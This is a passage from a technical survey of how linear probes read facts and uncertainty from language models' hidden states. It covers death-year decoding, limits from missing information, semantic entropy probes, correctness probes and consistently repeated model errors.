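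Finally, AttnLRP estimates which numbers matter to one answer about one person, whereas $s$ counts the nonzero weights in a single formula for everybody. If each person's answer relied on a different 20% of the numbers, that formula might need nearly all of them. Some numbers may also matter only because they make the model write a year rather than a word, and these would not help a probe decide between 1799 and 1450.

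A different version of the spread-out features idea could still be right. Liang and Tan's result suggests that ridge probes would do worse on uncertain names if the death years for those names were encoded along directions in which the hidden states vary little. Nobody appears to have checked whether they are.

### A limit from missing information

The explanation based on missing information requires no assumptions about how the hidden state arranges what it contains. Let $Y$ be the death year of a randomly chosen person, $h$ the hidden state for that person's name, and $g(h)$ the prediction of any probe, linear or not. The probe's average squared error has two parts:

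$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-g(h))^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid h)]}_{\text{missing information}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid h]-g(h))^2\big]}_{\text{imperfect probe}}$$

The missing-information part is the uncertainty about the year that remains even with the best possible prediction from $h$. The imperfect-probe part is the average squared distance between the probe's prediction and that best prediction. Spread-out features could increase this distance by making the probe harder to train. A better probe or more training data can reduce the imperfect-probe part but not the missing-information part.

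The law of total variance shows how large the missing-information part can be:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid h)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid h])$$

Both terms on the right are at least zero, so the missing-information part can't exceed the variance of the death years. Since the imperfect-probe part of the error can't be negative either, dividing the total error by $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ gives a limit for every probe:

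$$R^2 \le 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid h)]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

This is Garg's ceiling with the hidden state in place of the full input. Garg also notes that no predictor based on a model's hidden states can exceed the ceiling for the full input.

The step from this ceiling to sampled answers is new to this analysis and untested. Suppose a model's sampled answers follow the true distribution of $Y$ given $h$. Then the variance of the answers for a name equals $\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid h)$. If $v$ is the average of this variance over a segment of names, no probe on that segment can have an R² above $1 - v/\mathrm{Var}(Y)$.

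For a segment whose death years have a standard deviation of 50 years, the limits are:

| Typical spread of a model's answers (standard deviation) | Highest possible R² |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.96 |
| 20 years | 0.84 |
| 30 years | 0.64 |
| 40 years | 0.36 |

This would explain why probes do worse on uncertain names, and it also gives a prediction in years. Whatever the spread of the true dates, the probe's average squared error should be at least $v$. (Variance computed by dividing by the number of samples is slightly too small on average, so with 20 samples one should multiply it by 20/19.)

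Published correlations give mixed support for a strict version of this account. If every segment had the same spread of death years and every probe reached its limit, R² would fall linearly as $v$ rose. Wang and colleagues' results for variance are often far from linear. Extreme answers may explain this, but then the sampled variance isn't a good estimate of the uncertainty that remains given $h$.

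### When answers don't match the hidden state

Read literally, $\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid h)$ is always zero for a fixed fact. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proved that, in standard transformers, different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last token, and found no two prompts with the same hidden state in billions of comparisons across six models. The hidden state therefore identifies the name, which determines the year. Someone with an encyclopedia could in principle work out the name from $h$ and look up the year, for an R² of 1.

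But the date would then come from the encyclopedia. The limit is useful only if $h$ means just the features of the hidden state that a probe can apply to names outside its training data. For example, those features might indicate that someone was a French general under Napoleon. Napoleon's generals died in many different years, and the variance of those years is the relevant uncertainty. With this definition, the limit is somewhat fuzzy because, like Ethayarajh and colleagues' usable information, it depends on the type of probe and the training examples.

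The model's answers must also have the right spread. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested a related property, calibration, in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled answers at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. If a model is calibrated, then on questions where its confidence is 70%, for example, its most common answer is right 70% of the time. Base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated when they replied with a word or a sentence.

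Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that this calibration comes from ordinary pretraining. If a model were right only 60% of the time when it was 70% confident, it could reduce its training loss by giving its top answers on those questions slightly less probability. Training should already have made such an easy improvement. But the model can make this adjustment only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each answer. This is often hard if it reasons step by step first, and in their tests such reasoning broke the calibration. They proved part of this account and supported the rest with weaker theorems and experiments.

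Calibration is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that a model's answers have the right variance. If a model is 70% confident and right 70% of the time, its wrong answers may be off by one year or by a thousand. The variance is much larger in the second case, even though the calibration is the same.

The models in Wang and colleagues' experiment are also less likely to be calibrated, because they are all instruction-tuned. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke the calibration of sampled answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models and reported that tuning raised calibration error by 13.1% on average. The chat template, the standard formatting around a user's message, added another 2.7%. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), a Llama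 2 chat model's answers depended more on the wording of the question than its base version's answers, so sampling with only one wording can miss some of the uncertainty.

Overconfidence makes the calculated limit too high. If the answers have a standard deviation of 20 years but the hidden state leaves an uncertainty of 40 years, the calculated limit is 0.84 and the true one is 0.36. The correlation with probe scores can still remain, for example if tuning shrinks every variance by the same factor, because the order of the names stays the same.

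By this reasoning, the link between response uncertainty and decodability should be at least as strong in base models, whose answers are better calibrated, but Wang and colleagues found a stronger link only after instruction tuning. This is probably because base models often failed to answer the question at all, so the variance of their replies was a poor guide to what they had encoded.

Changing the temperature violates the assumption in a more predictable way. If a model's probabilities over years form a bell curve and it writes the year as a single token, a temperature of $T$ multiplies the variance by $T$. At temperature 0.5, a variance of 1,600 becomes 800, which raises the calculated limit from 0.36 to 0.68. The true limit stays the same because the hidden states don't change. But the temperature change affects all names in the same direction, which may be why the correlation remained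 reasonably strong between 0.1 and 1.

The model can also retrieve a fact after the layer that the probe reads. The remaining layers may use the name to retrieve a date stored in their weights. If so, the model answers consistently but the probe finds little. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe scores leveled off about halfway through the models, so retrieval after layer 25 of 32 is probably uncommon, at least for the kinds of facts they studied.

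In the opposite case, the hidden state contains usable information that later layers fail to turn into an answer. The answers then vary more than they need to, and a probe can exceed the calculated limit. Buckmann and colleagues' probes beat the models' written answers on obscure economic statistics, which suggests that this happens.

Sometimes the data alone can show that the model's answers don't follow the true distribution, as the limit assumes they do. If the average variance of the answers in a segment is larger than the variance of the true death years, the calculated limit is below zero. Even a constant guess can beat that, so the assumption must be false.

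### Rare names as a common cause

A model sees some facts thousands of times in training and others only once or twice. If rare facts lead both to varied answers and to poor probe scores, the two will be correlated even if neither causes the other.

The best evidence about hidden states comes from *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025). It studied OLMo 1B, OLMo 7B and GPT-J (6 billion parameters), three models with public training data. It used facts from 24 relations, such as a country's largest city or a company's CEO. Each fact pairs a subject, such as France, with an object, such as Paris.

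For each relation, Merullo and colleagues tried to replace much of the model's computation with a single linear function. If $s$ is now the subject's hidden state in a middle layer and $o$ is the final hidden state from which the model produces the object, the approximation is

$$o \approx Ws + b$$

They estimated $W$ from how $o$ responds to small changes in $s$, averaged over eight examples. They then used the function to edit hidden states. For example, they could edit the hidden state for Miles Davis to try to make the model say he played the guitar instead of the trumpet. The share of successful edits, called causality, measures how well the linear function captures the relation.

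They also searched about 2 trillion tokens of OLMo's training text and counted how often each subject appeared in the same training sequence as its object. Across relations, causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of these co-occurrences, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. How often the two appear together therefore seems to matter more than how often either one appears.

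Causality was reliably above 0.9 once the average number of co-occurrences passed roughly 1,000 in OLMo 7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo 1B. Some relations below these thresholds also had good linear functions. In the OLMo models, the pattern held even early in training, so it isn't just a result of longer training.

However, each data point is a whole relation. Countries and stars differ in many ways besides how often they appear in text, and averaging over a relation hides the variation between individual facts. Merullo and colleagues also tried to predict the frequency of individual terms from the quality of the linear function. Their predictions for objects were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time, but their predictions for subject-object pairs were barely better than always guessing the average.

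Predictions of how often a name appears in training data can be noisy. Princess Diana, the answer to questions about both Prince William's mother and Prince Harry's, appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data. The predicted count was 5,826 from William's entry and 131 from Harry's. Exceeding a relation's threshold of about 1,000 co-occurrences therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe can decode a particular fact.

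The names of stars and their constellations appear together only about 21 times on average in OLMo's training data. Given five examples, OLMo 7B named 84% of the constellations correctly, but the linear function's causality was only 44%. The model evidently retrieves these facts in some way that a single linear function doesn't capture. If this is common among rare facts, a linear probe may do badly on them even when the model answers well.

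For the effect of rarity on the answers themselves, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, provide more direct evidence. They wrote multiple-choice questions about things that appear in the training data of OLMo 2, and compared very common entities with ones that appear exactly once. The results for the model with 7 billion parameters were:

| | Common entities | Entities seen once |
|---|---|---|
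| Accuracy | 87% | 54% |
| Share of samples with the most common answer | 93% | 74% |
| Score of a linear probe for correctness | 82% | 84% |

The models thus answered much less consistently about rare entities, as the common-cause explanation requires. But the probe did about as well on rare entities as on common ones, and in the model with 32 billion parameters it scored higher on rare entities (84%) than on common ones (72%). Ye and colleagues conclude that models often encode rare facts but fail to retrieve them. If so, missing information would be a poor explanation for varied answers.

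This conclusion is doubtful because the probe predicts whether the model's answers are correct. Such a probe can succeed by detecting that the model is guessing, and the small model's even mix of right and wrong answers about rare entities made the task easier. A probe for an attribute such as death year could do much worse on the same entities, so the result is only weak evidence about whether the death years of rare entities are harder to decode.

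### Telling the explanations apart

Training the probes on different amounts of data would help show whether the relevant features are spread out or the information is missing. If the probes do badly on uncertain names only because the features are hard to learn, more examples should eventually close the gap with confident names. Some gap should remain if information is missing, however many examples are added.

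A calculation shows why one larger dataset isn't enough to decide. Suppose the hidden state has 300 numbers after compression, the death years have a standard deviation of 50 years, and the hidden state leaves an uncertainty of 10 years for confident names and 40 years for uncertain ones. For ordinary linear regression with $p$ normally distributed inputs and $n$ training examples, the expected squared error is

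$$\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid h)\left(1 + \frac{p}{n-p-1}\right)$$

| Training examples | R², confident names | R², uncertain names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| No limit | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Both groups have the same number of features and differ only in the missing information. The gap still shrinks at first as training data grows, because noisy targets make the weights harder to estimate. A researcher who stopped at 10,000 examples might take the shrinking gap as evidence for spread-out features, so the test needs several training sizes and an estimate of where the scores would level off.

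Comparing Lasso and ridge probes would test the sparsity argument more directly. If only a few numbers in the hidden state matter for confident names, a Lasso probe should beat a ridge probe on those names, and its advantage should shrink on uncertain ones. If the two probes do about equally well on both groups, the number of important features probably doesn't explain why uncertain names are harder to probe.

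The limit from missing information is easiest to test on base models, since their answers are more likely to have the right spread. Including a few example questions and answers in the prompt can get the model to reply with a year. For each segment, the researcher can compare the probe's average squared error with the average variance of the answers. If the assumption holds, the error should never be clearly below the variance, though it may come close with enough training data. An error regularly below the variance would suggest that the hidden states contain usable information that doesn't reach the answers.

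Testing whether response uncertainty and probe error both depend on how much information the hidden state contains requires a model with public training data, such as OLMo. Researchers can count how often each historical figure's name appears near the right death year, group people with similar counts, and check whether uncertain names are still harder to probe within each group. If rarity affects answers and probes separately, the relationship between uncertainty and probe error should mostly disappear within groups. If both depend on the information in the hidden state, some of the relationship should remain, because a model can learn one fact from 50 mentions and fail to learn another mentioned just as often.

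## Reading the model's uncertainty from its hidden states

Probes for response uncertainty work fairly well, though many published "uncertainty" probes predict whether the answer is correct instead. Predicting that a model's answers about when an obscure person died will vary requires only a sign that the model lacks information about that person, while predicting the date itself requires that information.

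### Why uncertainty can be easier to decode than the fact

When an answer is a single token, the entropy of the answers at temperature 1 is a fixed function of the final layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt. That hidden state therefore contains all the information needed to determine the entropy, so the missing information that limits probes for death years isn't a limit here. A linear probe may still predict the entropy badly, because the function isn't linear or because the probe reads an earlier layer. The argument applies less strictly to longer answers, whose probabilities also depend on hidden states at other positions.

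Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 famous presidents, whose death years the model always gets right, and 1,000 obscure bishops. If a bishop's hidden state indicates only that he was a medieval bishop, the best an attribute probe can do is guess the same year for every bishop, so its R² among the bishops is 0. But a probe that only recognizes bishops still separates uncertain names from certain ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.

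The same probe couldn't rank the bishops among themselves by uncertainty. An uncertainty probe could therefore score very well on a mixed dataset but poorly within one of Wang and colleagues' segments, where uncertainty varies much less. Nobody appears to have trained both kinds of probe on the same names. Wang and colleagues' data would make this easy, with the variance of each name's answers as a second target. So far, most of the evidence that uncertainty can be decoded comes from question answering.

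### Semantic entropy probes

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers to predict semantic entropy from the model's hidden states for a single answer. For each question, they had the model write one answer by always choosing the most probable token, and saved the hidden states. They then sampled ten more answers at temperature 1 and calculated discrete semantic entropy from them, which gave them a label without an answer key.

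They turned each entropy $H_j$ into a label of "high" or "low" using the threshold $\gamma$ that makes the two groups as uniform as possible. It minimizes

$$\sum_{H_j < \gamma} (H_j - \bar{H}_{\text{low}})^2 + \sum_{H_j \ge \gamma} (H_j - \bar{H}_{\text{high}})^2$$

where $\bar{H}_{\text{low}}$ and $\bar{H}_{\text{high}}$ are the group averages. For five questions with entropies of 0, 0.33, 0.50, 1.61 and 2.30, the best threshold lies between 0.50 and 1.61. Splitting the questions into equal halves worked almost as well. Either way, the labels lose detail, and because ten samples give only a rough estimate of entropy, some questions near the threshold end up on the wrong side.

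The probes read the hidden state at either the last token of the model's answer or the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. On short answers, probes on the answer had an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95 across four models and four datasets. Probes on the prompt did only slightly worse, so a single pass through the question is enough for a useful estimate of how much the answers will vary.

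Some of the highest scores were on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, where Llama-2 7B's entropy was very easy to predict even from early layers. Kossen and colleagues point out that BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, which have low entropy because they have few possible answers. A probe can do well just by recognizing these questions. Uncertainty probes need a baseline as much as attribute probes do, such as the score of a classifier that sees only the words of the question, but the paper doesn't report one.

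Kossen and colleagues took questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA and added a passage containing the answer to each. Llama-2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell, even though the probe had not been trained on questions with passages. Since the questions were the same, the probe's estimates can't have depended only on the type of question.

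*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a little more evidence. Probes on a small Qwen model predicted semantic entropy labels well on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions are rated by difficulty. The number of different answers per question overlapped heavily across the easy, medium and hard ratings, so the probes were probably not just detecting those ratings. Comparing the probes with a classifier trained on the question text would still be a stricter test.

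### Comparison with correctness probes

Kossen and colleagues also tested whether their entropy probes detect wrong answers as well as probes trained on correctness do. On the dataset used for training, the two did about equally well. The average AUROC of the entropy probes ranged from 0.020 below to 0.028 above that of the correctness probes, depending on the model.

The entropy probes did better than the other probes on new datasets, by an average of 0.077 to 0.105 for short answers, and by 0.022 and 0.062 for the two models that wrote full sentences. Neither kind of probe matched semantic entropy calculated from ten fresh samples, which takes about ten times as much computation.

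Kossen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the advantage. First, entropy is a property of the model itself, so hidden states may represent it more directly than correctness, which also depends on the outside world. Their probes support this explanation, since they predicted entropy more accurately than correctness. Second, correctness probes may learn shortcuts, such as recognizing a subject the model is bad at, that stop working when the questions change.

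Poor labels could be a third reason. Kossen and colleagues graded short answers by their word overlap with a reference answer. *From Signals to Transfer* checked a similar measure, Rouge-L, against a human grader on 100 answers per dataset. Rouge-L matched the human's grades on 85% of answers for TriviaQA but only 55% for SciQ, a set of science questions. A language model's grades matched the human's on 98% and 94%, respectively.

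Grading errors make a correctness probe worse but don't affect the training of an entropy probe. This fits the entropy probe's smaller advantage on full-sentence answers, which GPT-4 graded. However, those experiments also used larger models on average, so the difference may have another cause.

### Which signals transfer

*From Signals to Transfer* also compared 19 probe inputs, including hidden states, attention patterns and output probabilities, on seven datasets, while keeping the rest of the training the same. All the probes predicted correctness. The next table gives the AUROC for five of the inputs. The first column of scores averages over five models, and the other two are for Qwen3 8B.

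| Probe input | Same dataset | New dataset, same kind of task | Different kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states averaged over tokens and layers | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Last hidden state | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Token entropy | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

The lookback ratio measures how much attention goes to the prompt compared with the text the model has already written. Internal variance consists of just three numbers: the average token entropy and two measures of how much the hidden states differ between layers. One of these, the circular variance, is

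$$1 - \left\lVert \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \frac{\bar{h}_\ell}{\lVert \bar{h}_\ell \rVert} \right\rVert$$

where $\bar{h}_\ell$ is the average hidden state at layer $\ell$ and $L$ is the number of layers. It is 0 if the averages all point in the same direction and close to 1 if they point in very different directions.

Probes trained on full hidden states are clearly better when the test questions resemble the training questions. They lose this advantage when the task changes, for example from trivia to multiple choice, probably because full hidden states contain more task-specific shortcuts for the probe to learn. Probes trained on internal variance are somewhat less accurate on similar questions, but their accuracy barely drops when the task changes. The score for token entropy falls below 0.5, which means that the rule its probe learned on one dataset often ranked answers in the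 wrong order on another.

The results for Gemma 3 12B were broadly similar, though the ranking of the inputs changed considerably. Probes trained on short answers also had modest performance in a harder test, on individual claims in longer texts about people, books, cities and other subjects. For some combinations of input and subject, they performed close to chance. On Llama and Gemma, simple scores that require no training often did as well as the probes or better.

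These results weaken the case that entropy is the key to transfer, since a correctness probe can transfer fairly well with the right input. But *From Signals to Transfer* didn't train any probes on semantic entropy. A fair comparison would train probes for both targets on the same inputs, with reliable grades for correctness.

More recent results show that a probe can be more accurate than sampling, at least when labeled answers are available to train it. Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, had four models answer TriviaQA questions and then judge their own answers, and used a probe on the hidden states to predict correctness. The probe's AUROC was 0.87 to 0.90, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for semantic entropy from samples.

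The paper's main proposed method, which models how each layer's output depends on the previous layer's, improves very little on a probe trained on the raw hidden states. On multiple-choice questions, its best AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.812, compared with 0.811 for the probe.

### Predicting the final answer during reasoning

When a model reasons step by step, its uncertainty about the final answer can change with every token. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tested whether a probe can follow these changes in Llama 3.2 3B. They started with one written solution to a problem. At each token, they tried the most probable alternatives, sampled many continuations from each and recorded the final answers. They then weighted these answers by the alternatives' probabilities to get $o_t$, the distribution over final answers at token $t$. The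 procedure can take millions of tokens for one solution, so a probe that replaces it would save a lot of computation.

The probe predicts the whole distribution from the hidden state at token $t$. Its loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution $q_t$ is from $o_t$:

$$D(o_t \,\Vert\, q_t) = \sum_k o_t(k) \ln \frac{o_t(k)}{q_t(k)}$$

The loss is 0 for a perfect prediction. If the true split between two answers is 70% to 30%, predicting 50% to 50% gives a loss of 0.08 and predicting 90% to 10% gives a loss of 0.15. Overconfidence leads to a high loss, and assigning zero probability to an answer that can occur makes the loss infinite.

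On ten algebra problems, the average losses were:

| Prediction from | KL loss |
|---|---|
| Llama's own hidden states (layer 8) | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 2B's hidden states (layer 8) | 0.19 |
| Always the majority answer | 0.85 |
| Equal probability for every answer | 1.53 |

The second model, Gemma, controls for what the text reveals. For example, a solution that has just reached "x = 40" makes the final answer obvious. Gemma processed the same text as Llama, so a probe on Gemma's hidden states can use such clues but not Llama's internal state. The probe on Llama's hidden states had a lower loss, which suggests that they contain information about Llama's future answer that isn't apparent from the text. In later layers, the loss stayed low for Llama and rose for Gemma.

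The gap could also arise because Gemma is smaller and worse at the algebra. A stronger control would be a larger model that predicts the answer from the text at least as well as Llama could. The experiment also used only ten problems and tested the probes on other tokens from the same solutions. Since $o_t$ often stays nearly constant for long stretches, a probe can do fairly well by copying the value at neighboring tokens. This helps both models' probes, so the comparison is still informative, but the 0.11 is weak evidence of how the probe would do on a new problem.

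A baseline that gives every answer the same probability has an average loss of $\ln K$ minus the average entropy of $o_t$, where $K$ is the number of possible answers. If $K$ is five, the usual number of choices in this dataset, a loss of 1.53 implies an average entropy of only about 0.08. Llama would then have put nearly all the probability on one answer at most tokens, so there would have been little uncertainty to measure, and the probe would mostly have predicted which answer was coming.

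Zur and colleagues also changed the hidden states while the model was writing. They added the average difference between hidden states in solutions that ended in a chosen answer and those that ended in another one. In a problem about the sale of a book, this often changed the final answer before the model wrote the word "loss", but almost never afterward. Across four problems, success had an average correlation of 0.64 with the chosen answer's original probability (both on a log scale). So changing the hidden states can change the answer while the model is undecided, which can't be inferred from a probe's score alone.

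Results differ for correctness probes. *From Signals to Transfer* found that hidden states from a second model were often about as good for judging claims as those from the model that wrote them. This makes sense if judging a claim mostly requires knowledge of the subject, which any good model can have, while predicting a model's next answer depends more on that model's own state.

### One kind of uncertainty or several

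*Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* reports that linear probes trained to predict whether a model's answers are correct on one dataset often fail on another. If the model had a single internal signal of uncertainty, a probe trained on trivia should also work on algebra. The paper describes separate probes for 16 datasets. In the base models, the probes generally did best on their own dataset and often fell to near chance on others. Related datasets overlapped more, with considerable overlap among three sets of math problems. Probes also transferred better in an instruction-tuned Llama model.

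The paper also compared the probes' weights, which define a direction in the space of hidden states. Most pairs of directions were nearly perpendicular. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because noise alone can make directions look unrelated. If two probes' weights each consist of the same true direction plus independent noise $n$ times as long, the cosine of the angle between them is about

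$$\frac{1}{1+n^2}$$

With $n = 3$, the cosine is only 0.1, even though both probes contain the same signal. The noise may hardly affect their predictions if the hidden states vary little in the directions of the noise. Training two probes on separate halves of one dataset would show how much of the difference is due to noise.

The failed transfers are better evidence, but the paper reports accuracy, which depends on the threshold a probe uses to separate right answers from wrong ones. A probe could rank the answers in a new dataset correctly and still score near 50% because its threshold is wrong for that dataset. AUROC would avoid this problem because it depends only on the ranking.

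There is separate evidence that ambiguity and missing knowledge look different in the hidden states. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews trained probes to recognize ambiguous questions, then used them to predict errors on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.435, compared with 0.685 for a probe trained on correctness. A probe that detects ambiguous questions can therefore be useless for detecting questions the model can't answer. It would be safer to speak of several signals that predict errors than of several kinds of uncertainty, since none of these probes was trained to predict the spread of sampled answers.

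### When the training questions are too easy

Training a correctness probe requires examples of wrong answers, which become harder to find as models improve. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* simulates this problem with 1,000 easy questions, on which all three models tested were more than 90% accurate. A probe trained on these questions learns to output high confidence almost all the time. On GPQA, Llama 3.1 8B was right 25% of the time, but the probe that read its hidden state before the answer gave an average confidence of roughly 97%.

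The proposed solution is to damage the model temporarily. One version randomly disables parts of the attention layers (dropout), and another trains the model to do worse on some of the easy questions (unlearning). The damaged model makes more mistakes for the probe to learn from. The researcher then applies the probe to the original model, whose answers are unaffected.

The damage has to be large enough to cause uncertainty but small enough that the hidden states still resemble the original ones. The average cosine similarity between the damaged and original states was 0.91 at a dropout rate of 4% and 0.49 at 24%. Without hard questions to test on, Hager and colleagues chose the amount of damage that made the probe's predictions on easy questions vary the most.

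The main measure of success was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A lower score is better. Dropout improved the score in 11 of 12 combinations of model, test set and probe position, and unlearning improved it in 10. For the overconfident probe on GPQA, dropout lowered the score from 0.719 to 0.267.

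This is a large improvement, but the original probe was very bad. If a model's accuracy is $a$, always predicting a probability of $a$ gives a Brier score of $a(1-a)$, which is 0.186 for Llama on GPQA. The best method beat this constant guess in only two of the 12 combinations. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because nobody would know the accuracy on hard questions in advance, but it shows that the gain comes mostly from lower confidence overall. The probes did not get consistently better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and dropout reduced the AUROC in half the combinations.

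Semantic entropy probes avoid part of this problem because they don't need an answer key, which makes difficult training questions much easier to produce. For example, a researcher could ask when thousands of obscure bishops died without looking up the dates. But the probes would also fail if the model's answers to each training question all agreed, since there would be no high-entropy examples.

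## Where consistency and decodability come apart

Response uncertainty does not reliably indicate what a probe can find. A model may repeat the same wrong answer in every sample, or it may almost never write a correct answer that a probe can identify in a list. Most of the evidence comes from correctness probes, which estimate whether an answer the model has already written is correct, so it applies only indirectly to attribute probes like those in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

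### Thirty samples per question

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues tested four older Mistral and Llama 3 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question at temperature 1 and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. They then trained a separate probe to recognize each pattern from the hidden states of a single answer.

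| Pattern | Definition | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | At least half the samples are refusals | 0.85–0.88 |
| Consistently correct | At least half are right | 0.81–0.88 |
| Consistently incorrect | At least half give the same wrong answer | 0.59–0.67 |
| Two competing | A right and a wrong answer, each at least five times and at similar rates | 0.61–0.68 |
| Many answers | More than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

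The probes could detect when a model had no settled answer, much as uncertainty probes do, but they were little better than chance at detecting wrong answers that the model had settled on.

Part of this gap may come from how the patterns divide the questions. If the hidden states differ mainly in how firmly the model favors the right answer, a linear probe can separate either end of that scale from everything else, but not a group in the middle. Questions with two competing answers probably lie in the middle, and so do many of the consistently incorrect ones, since half of their samples can be something other than the repeated error. The low scores therefore don't prove that a repeated error looks just like a right answer in the hidden states.

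Orgad and colleagues also trained correctness probes and used them to choose among the 30 answers. These probes read the hidden state at the words of the actual answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model on TriviaQA, probing there gave an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the response.

Choosing the answer with the highest probe score improved this model's accuracy on trivia, math and a test of gender bias. The gain was minimal on trivia questions that the model mostly got right. It reached 30 to 40 points in some groups where the model had no preference for the right answer, because it usually gave a wrong one, wavered between two, or gave many. (The paper labels the last group as the one in which the right answer never appears. This must be a slip, because no method of choosing could help there.)

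These groups had the most room for improvement, since they consist of questions the model often gets wrong, and a 40-point gain within one group is a much smaller gain across the whole dataset. But the result is hard to explain by uncertainty alone. All 30 answers are to the same question, so a signal that the question is difficult would be the same for each and couldn't help choose between them. The hidden states must therefore contain some information about the individual answers.

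### Errors that a model always repeats

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a much stricter definition of a consistent error. All 15 samples drawn at temperature 0.5 must have the same meaning as the model's wrong answer at temperature zero. A model that meets this requirement could still sometimes give other answers, because an answer with a 90% probability at temperature 0.5 has a 21% chance of appearing in all 15 samples.

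Tan and colleagues counted these errors on SciQ for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, but repeated errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of bigger models' mistakes, which makes sampling less useful for finding mistakes.

They then compared how well several methods separate each kind of error from right answers. These are the ranges of AUROC over four models and two datasets:

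| Method | Repeated errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

The failure of semantic entropy follows almost entirely from the definition. If all the repeated errors have an entropy of zero, no right answer can have a lower one, and the best result is a tie. With $q$ for the share of right answers that also have zero entropy, and ties counted as half,

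$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{q}{2} \le 0.5$$

The lowest score, 0.36, would mean that 73% of right answers were unanimous too. A few scores are slightly above 0.5, presumably because the samples used to select the errors differed from those used to calculate entropy.

A correctness probe can separate varying errors from right answers just by detecting uncertainty. This doesn't work for repeated errors, and the probe's score falls. The score is still well above chance, so correctness probes evidently detect something besides uncertainty.

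The signal that the probe detects may not be specific to the model that wrote the answer. On repeated errors by Qwen2.5 7B in SciQ, a probe on the model's own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on Llama 3.2 3B, which had only processed the same question and answer, scored 0.813. With Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the score was 0.869, and the best combination gave the 7B model's own probe no weight. The larger model's probe may do well because that model can answer the question correctly, but the 3B model's score suggests that much of the signal is available to any model that processes the text.

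*Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes a hidden state as a mixture of public information, which any model can extract from the question, and private information, such as whether this particular model retrieved the fact. Training a probe on another model's hidden states to predict the first model's correctness estimates the public part. Only the private part could be evidence that a model has special access to its own mistakes.

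A second model can't catch every repeated error, because models share some of them. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found more overlap when pairs of models judged whether fixed claims were true. Probes on both models accepted 9.1% of the false claims on average, compared with the 5.4% expected if their errors were independent. Some of the difference between the two studies comes from the task, since yes-or-no judgments leave fewer ways to be wrong.

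### Errors about well-known people

Strong associations can lead a model to a wrong answer. For example, a model may name Chicago instead of Honolulu as Barack Obama's birthplace because he is closely associated with Chicago. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the model's internal states differ between such errors and correct answers.

They asked Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model for people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, using 12,293 questions based on Wikidata. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the person's name, so later tokens could no longer draw on it, and measured the change in the model's output. With $P$ for the original distribution, $Q$ for the distribution after blocking, and $M$ for the average of the two, their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

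$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P \,\Vert\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(Q \,\Vert\, M)$$

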